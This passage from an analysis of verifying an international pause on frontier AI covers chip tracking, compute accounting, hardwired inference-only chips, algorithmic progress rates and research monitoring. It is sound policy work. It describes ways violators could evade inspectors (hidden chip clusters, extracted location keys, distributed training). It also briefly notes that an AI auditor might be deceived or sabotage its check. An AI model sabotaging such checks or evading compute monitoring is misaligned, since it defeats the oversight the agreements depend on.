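The last row matters most for enforcement. In Drexler's 1992 specification, a production system doubles its own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, one 10 kg factory that only copied itself would become more than 1,000 factories, weighing about 10 tonnes in total, after ten doublings, or about 28 hours. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month, so a similar inspection schedule would leave no time to respond.

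However, ten tonnes of factories would need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so they might be easier to find than the first factory. Drexler's estimates also describe a mature technology. A government would have to develop it first, and that work might be much more visible.

Experts interviewed for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* disagreed about whether a country could develop the technology in secret. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a hidden government programme might succeed in as little as ten years. Outsiders might notice if leading physicists and chemists stopped publishing, but he thought the government could hire less prominent ones. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected outsiders to notice gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. He also thought secrecy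 would slow the work, because early progress in a field often comes from unplanned discoveries elsewhere.

Drexler told GiveWell that informed observers would see advances, such as stiffer structures and more moving parts, well before molecular manufacturing matured. He considered a secret project implausible "in the present climate". One reason, according to Marblestone, was that no government had made the technology a priority.

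That reason would be less reassuring during a suspension. If governments thought the technology dangerous enough to suspend, some would also think it valuable enough to develop in secret, and researchers would no longer publish the advances that observers need to see. Biopreparat also left gaps in staff and supplies that an informed observer could notice. Marblestone's case is still stronger for the early years, because today's experiments need specialised microscopes and, in the Canadian work described earlier, temperatures near absolute zero. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a large development programme but very little chance of finding a finished desktop factory.

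### Treaties for nanotechnology

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, sketched two treaties for "inner space", his term for the world of atoms and molecules. The first would permit only peaceful nanotechnology. It copies much of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, including an article that opens stations on the Moon to visitors from other countries. Countries have little experience of using that article, because none has a base on the Moon. Howard's version would open every nanotechnology facility on reasonable advance notice, so inspectors could easily miss equipment that somebody had carried out of the building before they arrived.

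Howard's second treaty would ban nanotechnology altogether. A new international organisation would monitor the ban and inspect sites that a party to the treaty suspected. Howard left the methods to an annex he did not write. The ban would also cover any engineering of atoms and molecules, including much ordinary science. He acknowledged that the same principle would lead to the abolition of nuclear power and nuclear research.

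Howard acknowledged that it would be hard to establish the purpose of a project, detect violations or inspect companies without exposing their secrets. He noted that the talks on biological weapons were facing the same problems. But he feared that if governments waited until the technology was better defined, they would be too late to control it.

In *Anticipating Military Nanotechnology* (2004), the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed that governments limit particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons and very small robots, before anyone deployed them. This would leave civilian research alone, and inspectors could look for finished weapons instead of judging the purpose of every laboratory, though very small robots would still be hard to find. In an earlier paper, archived by the Foresight Institute, Gubrud warned that secret and rapidly changing arsenals would leave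 less time for decisions and make every country less sure it could retaliate. He thought arms control would have to come with collective security and general limits on military forces.

Phoenix and Drexler proposed a different limit in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They argued that nanofactories would not need machines that could move about, live off natural materials or evolve, so governments could ban anything resembling a self-replicating machine without giving up the technology. They considered ordinary weapons made in nanofactories a greater danger, because these would be easier to build and armies would have more reason to want them. Their ban would leave those weapons to arms control.

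Drexler also suggested building the restrictions into the equipment. A factory could be designed not to make weapons or copies of itself. For research, he imagined a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Researchers could send in instructions and receive results, but any attempt to break the casing would set off a charge that destroyed everything inside. Such restrictions might prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, but they would not stop a government from building its own factory without them, and Drexler expected somebody to do so eventually.

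### The price in liberty

Drexler thought that only universal "policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent development forever, and he called this a cure about as dangerous as the disease.

Kurzweil made a similar objection to Joy. He accepted narrow restrictions, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but argued that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian government, deprive people of cures and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. The last point is stronger for research that fits in a room, including some AI research on small clusters, than for work that needs a huge factory.

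In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a technology could ever be dangerous enough to justify intensive policing of individuals. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. People have drawn many useful ones and some harmful ones, but never a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if physics had allowed people to make them from sand in a kitchen. Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states.

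To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would watch for forbidden work and alert human monitors. He was not proposing that governments introduce the tags now, and he discussed how a tyrant could abuse them. He argued that if there were an easy way to destroy a city, even very intrusive surveillance might be better than the alternative.

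The evidence from biology shows that dangerous work is getting cheaper, but not that a lone amateur can already do it, so the condition in that argument may not yet be met. Watching everybody would also produce the same kind of false alarms as the biological protocol, but many more of them. If the software wrongly accused one in 100,000 of the world's people each day, the police would have about 80,000 innocent people to investigate.

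Government surveillance of citizens also does little to stop violations by governments. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, and its police protected the secrecy of Biopreparat. Bostrom recognises that policing individuals would not be enough, so he also considers a global authority that could restrain states. The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the danger of such an authority in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past tyrannies had foreign rivals and existed alongside freer, richer countries. A worldwide tyranny would have no rivals and no freer countries to be compared with, so it might last indefinitely. People like Pasechnik would also have no country to defect to.

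Governments can take some precautions that restrict freedom much less, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and protecting scientists who report violations. An agreement could also promise asylum to people who report their own governments. These measures would have a fair chance against a careless group or a large programme with many employees. They would protect much less against a small government team that made its own materials and trusted its members.

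## Monitoring the computing that frontier AI needs

A small team like that could not train a frontier AI model in a back room, because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town uses. In those respects frontier AI is more like uranium enrichment than biology, and most plans for verifying a suspension start with the chips.

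Chips are harder to inspect than uranium in one way, because they keep no physical trace of the calculations they have done. Inspectors can take swabs from an enrichment plant to find out how far its operators have enriched their uranium. With chips, they need to know where the chips are and monitor them while they run.

### How many chips would a violation take?

That depends on the size of the training run and on how long the violator will wait. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training typically uses perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The number of chips needed is then

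N = C / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × t)

- N is the number of chips.
- C is the size of the run in FLOP.
- t is the time available in seconds.

The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

| Training run | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 16 | 18 days | 22 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 100 days | 0.4 megawatts |
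| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14,500 | 2.7 years | 20 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 100 days | 200 megawatts |

The site in the last row would draw about a quarter as much power as San Diego. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, its chips alone would cost about $4.5 billion. A government could hardly hide such a building, though it might disguise its purpose. Using a tenth of the chips would make the site less conspicuous, but the run would take almost three years.

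A breach of MIRI's 10²⁴ cap would be much easier to hide. The 290 chips would cost about $9 million, fit in one room and use about as much electricity as 300 American homes. Sixteen chips would use no more power than ten electric kettles, and nobody could find them from outside.

Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, argues that any discussion of verification has to start with how large a violation is worth worrying about. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. If training runs are dangerous only at that scale, inspectors have a fairly easy job. A secret model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which people can already use, so missing one would do little harm today, but the harm would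 grow each year as algorithms improved.

### Counting chips at the factory

An advanced AI chip joins a logic die, which does the calculations, to stacks of very fast memory known as high-bandwidth memory. Few companies can make these parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and only the German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors.

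Inspectors would probably do best to count chips at the packaging stage. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while one at a logic factory would have to pick them out from a much larger flow of other products. Inspectors could then check their count against the memory makers' sales records.

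Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would halt production at any factory that refused to let inspectors track its output. In the worst case, governments could stop all production of new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because so few plants make them. The paper also considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex. Barnett raises the speculative danger that someone may find a way to make AI chips without these enormous factories.

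Counting AI chips does not stop their number from growing. Gan points out that if both sides keep adding compute during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability has not changed. A pause therefore becomes harder to protect each year if companies can keep buying ordinary AI chips.

### Finding the chips already sold

Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that owners first declare their chips. Inspectors would visit to count them, and cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether any had been removed.

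Fithian is optimistic about finding undeclared chips, because chips are expensive and companies leave records when they make them, sell them and claim tax deductions for them. An American business that did not report spending $10 million on computers to the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

Tax records would help a government find chips that its own companies were hiding, but they would help much less against a government that was hiding chips itself, because it controls the tax office. Foreign suppliers' records would be better evidence, as they were when inspectors traced Iraq's growth medium. But smugglers avoid leaving such records, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggling among the ways China has obtained American chips.

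How complete the census must be depends on the size of the training runs the agreement has to prevent. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. The other 10,000 would need about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days to complete one of 10²⁴. A 1 per cent error would be tolerable if the agreement had to prevent only frontier-sized runs, but far too large if it had to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's. Hidden chips would also break down over time, and a violator could not easily replace them once inspectors were tracking new production.

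The census could leave out home computers, since MIRI considers most ordinary processors and graphics cards too weak to need monitoring for now. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also predicts little effect on consumer hardware.

### Moving the chips to declared sites

MIRI's draft requires the larger clusters to be moved to declared sites, which would leave inspectors with fewer places to visit. At each site, inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work compares these visits to inspections under START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and concludes that the visits could begin almost immediately with current technology.

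Declared sites would also make an open breach obvious. If a government expelled the inspectors, the other parties would know that day, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 145,000 chips would then take 100 days.

A chip could also report its own location. Several computers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but another machine could answer in its place if somebody extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart do not think current chips are secure enough to stop a government from extracting it.

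Violators could respond by spreading a training run over many small sites. This is difficult now because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but researchers are reducing that amount. Scher and Thiergart think several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. On the assumptions above, 29 such clusters could complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Each would draw about 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre.

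This is a strong objection to searching for suspicious buildings, and it is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead. A violator still needs 145,000 chips, wherever he puts them. Spreading them across more sites also requires more staff and network connections, and creates more places where somebody might notice. But inspectors would have to monitor fairly small data centres too, which would make the system larger and more expensive.

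The cost of monitoring affects whether the agreement survives. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, halving that cost keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation not worthwhile from the start. The exact month depends on his assumptions, but the result suggests that inspections should not be designed as if governments would pay any price for them.

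### What are the chips computing?

Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. A company that claims to be using a hundred thousand chips only for inference therefore needs some way to prove it.

The company could keep a log of what each chip did. Inspectors would choose some of the logged jobs and rerun them on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether the results matched. The company would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it resembles the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their uranium.

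It also shares the weakness of those accounts, because a small percentage error at a huge plant is a large amount. A 1,000-megawatt site could hold about 700,000 H100s. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the chips' time, the unexplained 5 per cent would equal about 36,000 chips working continuously. Those chips would need about 13 months for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 19 hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

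Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips must repeatedly share updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full update at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, while a question to a finished model and its answer total a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Companies could still serve customers, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

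A group of 128 H100s would need about 300 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, so the limit would seriously hinder frontier training. But it would be a poor way to enforce a low cap, because the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

Inspectors might also try to recognise training from outside, by measuring power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would catch a government trying to disguise its training. The method would work better if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what the permitted work looked like.

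All these methods target training, on the assumption that it is the dangerous part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training (further training of an existing model). If developers have already trained a dangerous model, authorities need to control who runs it, which is harder because a finished model can run on few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a check on what models are doing would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

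Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is inference, before the developer updates its weights. Extra inference can partly replace training, as *Beyond Training* warns, so an inspector could confirm that nobody was training and still miss an important advance.

### What is ready now?

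Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to start very soon. But most of the methods they examined would take years of research to be ready. Inspectors with wide physical access could make up for much of the missing technology.

| Method | What it still needs | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Permission to enter | Almost immediate |
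| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Political support | Available now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | No firm estimate |
| A secure monitoring processor beside each chip | Design, testing and fitting to existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| Reliable remote location checks | Chips that resist tampering by governments | Years |
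| A data centre that both sides trust | Secure equipment and an agreed way to check it | Years |

The monitoring processor could compare snapshots of a chip's memory with the work the owner had declared, or control which other chips that chip could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart gave their estimate of under two years in November 2024. Two years later, Fithian still described the verification tools as unfinished, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* lists largely the same unsolved problems. The estimates are for how long the work would take once someone seriously undertook it, so they don't predict when the tools will be ready.

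AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that verification need not wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They could learn what the engineers are training from these records instead of inferring it from electricity use. This is the best available argument for not waiting, at least for known laboratories. Inspectors would not find a secret laboratory this way, so governments would still need a census of chips.

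### The Oxford Martin report

Foreign inspectors inside a laboratory could learn more than they need to verify a suspension. A Chinese inspector at OpenAI could take home training methods worth billions of dollars, and an American inspector in China might come across military work. Vaynman and Volpe's account of arms control predicts this problem because AI has both civilian and military uses and is spreading through the economy and the armed forces.

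In July 2025 a large group of researchers led from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published a report on this problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
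- Future treaties may need to regulate even that secret work in detail.

A method that works under all four should also work if conditions turn out to be easier. The researchers then judged which agreements governments could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
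| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A suspension of frontier training belongs in the fifth row. The researchers think governments could verify such rules within a few years by putting simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that each side had checked. This centre would examine evidence from the monitored sites and report whether they had kept the rules, without revealing the models or data to either side. Rules on weapons are harder to verify because weapons move around and armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine how their weapons behave.

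The "No" in the fifth row seems to contradict AI Frontiers because the two sources make different assumptions about what governments will accept. Harack and colleagues want a system that governments could accept even for their most secret computing, while AI Frontiers assumes that governments are worried enough to let inspectors read a company's messages. This gap can narrow if technology reduces what inspectors have to see, or if fear of AI makes governments tolerate more inspection.

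A few people have produced much of this research. Aaron Scher led MIRI's draft agreement, wrote the 2024 report with Thiergart and contributed to the Oxford report. The shared conclusion that verification looks feasible is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it. No government has tried any of the more advanced methods on a rival's data centres.

### The hardwired pause

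In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that instead proposes gradually replacing the world's AI chips with ones that cannot practically train a frontier model. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, which Mint also published in English.

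Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips. To train a model, a chip must calculate how each weight should change and store the new value. An inference-only chip could not do some of these operations efficiently. Its makers could also design it to run only approved models. As factories made more of the new chips, governments would phase out the old ones so nobody could use them to restart the race. Scientists could still train models for declared research in internationally supervised centres.

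Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, already sells an extreme version of such a chip, with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, permanently built into the silicon. The company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user at around 200 watts, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. The chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If most legitimate inference moved to chips like this, a large order for high-bandwidth memory would itself be suspicious.

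Taalas has demonstrated the idea only on a model with 8 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. Its chip also has room for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so it does not completely fix what the model can do. Chips that merely specialise in inference would not be enough. MIRI warns that a determined government might train models on some of those already on the market, so designers would have to deliberately make training impractical.

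Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for ten years, it would rise about 59,000-fold. Developers could then match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in 15 days. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow that progress. Unless it did, a ten-year hardwired pause would require restrictions on the research itself.

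Their article does not estimate what the plan would cost. They argue that countries would keep the economic benefits of running existing models, and that a pause would make model-specific chips a better investment, since a new model would no longer make them obsolete within months. The costs would still be large. At 2025 prices, the H100s for a single 1,000-megawatt site would cost about $22 billion, so governments that retired such chips early would be destroying valuable equipment or paying to replace it. Waiting for the chips to wear out would be cheaper but would leave them available for cheating for years. The companies whose models won approval could also become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them, as they acknowledge in Mint.

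| | MIRI's inspected sites | Harack and colleagues' scheme | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Where chips are and how much training they do | Which calculations data centres may run | What new chips are able to do |
| What outsiders need to see | Sites, and the code and data for larger training runs | Mainly the monitoring hardware and its results | Chip factories and designs, plus old chips until they retire |
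| When it could start | Inspections almost at once | After a few years of development | Gradually, as factories switch production |
| Greatest weakness | Small hidden clusters | Equipment that nobody has yet built or trusted | Existing chips and better algorithms |

The designs could work together. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, while engineers developed monitoring hardware for existing data centres and factories switched to making inference-only chips. The hardwired pause in particular would need something like the other two in its early years, because older chips could still train models.

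### Chips made in China

All three designs are easier if a few suppliers in friendly countries make every important chip, but China is trying to end that arrangement. PauseAI's *building the pause button* cites a June 2024 report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make 7-nanometre AI chips with older lithography machines. That left SMIC about three years behind the best factories, and many of its chips did not work. Fithian thinks China has come closer than anyone else to building the whole supply chain at home but still needs important components from abroad.

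For now, a shortage of chips would make it harder for China to cheat. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If Beijing diverted 145,000 chips to a secret run, Chinese companies would probably feel the loss. American cheating could be harder to detect, because the same number of chips would be a much smaller share of the country's total. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand more intrusive inspections in the United States than in China.

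Scher and Thiergart think American export controls help future inspections by keeping chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part. But the controls also encourage China to build factories that foreign suppliers cannot monitor or cut off. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips at those factories as they would anywhere else. If it refused, Fithian thinks other governments could slow it down considerably, but forcing a pause on a great power would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday says the researchers studied only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped.

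The most important factories for inspectors are outside both countries, in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Before anyone could count chips there, the two governments would have to agree on who could sign for Taiwan and whether Chinese inspectors could enter its factories.

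## Monitoring AI research itself

Inspectors could count chips to learn how much computing a country can do, but a limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### How quickly would a compute limit wear away?

The calculations so far have assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Anson Ho and colleagues published that figure in 2024, after studying language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, not later steps such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

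Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on which generation is used, since two of them imply a gain of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold.

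MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, looked at the least compute anyone had used to reach a given test score between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers know that the capability is possible and can train small models on the output of larger ones.

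The individual results behind those figures ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought this spread made the method unreliable, and one added that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. Scher expected the true figure to be 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it lay between 2 and 200.

If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a capability that needs *R* times the permitted compute comes within the limit after

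t = ln(R) / ln(g) years

The last column below uses a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's cap.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Capability needing 100 times the limit | Capability needing 500 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Frontier models across many tests | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
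| Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The catch-up rows apply only to capabilities that some model had already reached when the suspension began. They suggest that developers might soon rebuild the best existing model within the limit, but provide much less evidence about when anyone could build a better one.

Other estimates do little to narrow the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold and a likely range of 2 to 50. A capability needing 100 times the limit would stay out of reach for more than six years at twofold, but for only 14 months at 50-fold. Negotiators who set a limit today could not know how long it would keep such a capability out of reach.

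### Would the gains continue during a suspension?

All these rates come from years when AI research was legal and well funded, and researchers had more chips to experiment with each year. A suspension would change those conditions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain over 11 years reported in Ho's 2024 study. They removed improvements from a small modern language model to see how much each had helped. Together, the removed improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated from other research that further improvements explained less than another tenfold.

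They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach one level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. When the team extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the progress they could explain. On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from applying a few good ones with more compute. If so, a cap on compute would slow that progress too.

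That would help anyone designing a suspension, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work on small models. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the progress to better training data, which may depend less on scale.

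Researchers often need only a little compute to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts and the larger tests that showed whether an idea still worked in a big model, so the real requirement may be higher. The amount of hardware used was also rising, and if the trend he found continues, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A strict suspension would therefore probably slow the gains, but nobody has measured by how much, and a treaty that relied on the slowdown could fail within two or three years.

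### What could inspectors check?

In June 2026 Scher published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI describes as early work. He asked how governments could tell whether forbidden research was being done by secret government projects, well-known AI companies, or academics and others with modest resources. He left open which research they should forbid.

How easily monitors can detect an experiment depends first on how much computing it needs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so a researcher who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs to run a larger experiment, which is easier to detect.

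Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to keep in touch with many of them. If a government recruited the best of them for a secret project, colleagues might notice their absence.

A legal ban would also discourage research by people whom inspectors never meet. Most companies obey the law, and investors would avoid an illegal business. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate would not apply to a government that ordered the research itself and protected those who did it.

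He lists 28 measures, which fall into four groups. A few of them prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Measures | Examples | How ready are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, search warrants | Mostly usable now, but international warrants need a new legal procedure |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Signed declarations by staff are easy; reliable automated code review needs more work |
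| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what models are working on | Most need substantial research |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Tighter security, limits on AI that can do AI research | Security can improve now, but tests cannot prove that a model lacks a skill |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding a secret project. Whistleblowers need a good reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

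A government could still intercept employees' messages or punish them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that employees may also know too little to recognise a violation. It suggests that inspectors ask them in interviews whether their employer's declarations match what they have seen. Interviewing everyone would be difficult at a firm as large as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

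Whistleblowing would also protect China better than it would protect the United States. The 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed July's public letter are the kind of people who might report an American violation. A Chinese engineer who reported one would run a much greater personal risk, and Biopreparat kept its secret for some 15 years even with tens of thousands of staff. American negotiators would therefore have reason to want other evidence of Chinese compliance.

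Interviews and searches could provide some evidence of banned research. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, though the official's presence could also keep the researcher from speaking freely. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of their files might find what an interview missed. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve the search warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows short-notice inspections of any site, which the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no country has ever used that power.

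Intelligence agencies could look for purchases, recruitment and unusual communications. They could also read the scientific literature, as the IAEA does. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin. A similar silence about AI would be weaker evidence, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

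Scher favours automated checks for known companies. An AI system could read all their code and research documents and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. Each company would have to prove that it had submitted everything, and both governments would have to trust an AI system that might be deceived or might sabotage the check.

Scher also wants inspectors to review training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. If a secret team discovered a better algorithm on a few dozen chips, it would probably want to run it on a much larger cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors there could ask where the algorithm came from. This is the most promising idea on the list, because inspectors could keep secret discoveries off the largest computers without having to find every small laboratory. It fails if the team has a large enough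 data centre of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

### When AI does the research

A secret project has so far needed both skilled people and computers. AI companies are now automating much of their own engineers' work, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government could then run a project with a small, trusted staff. Fewer people would know about it, so fewer could report it, and interviews with well-known scientists would reveal little.

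AI systems that do research do all their thinking on chips, so the operator of a data centre can record the ideas they generate, the code they write and the experiments they run. Nobody can record a human scientist's thoughts in this way. Software could then search the AI systems' records for forbidden work. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

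The records help only if inspectors have access to the chips, and a finished model can run on only a few. Barnett notes that the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how a developer could prove to a foreign government that it has deleted them all.

Scher would therefore prefer to stop companies from building models that can do AI research. One option is to limit computer code to 5 per cent of the training data and test the finished model. This would make coding assistants much less useful. It may also be too late, since Amodei said in September that AI had begun to help build its successors.

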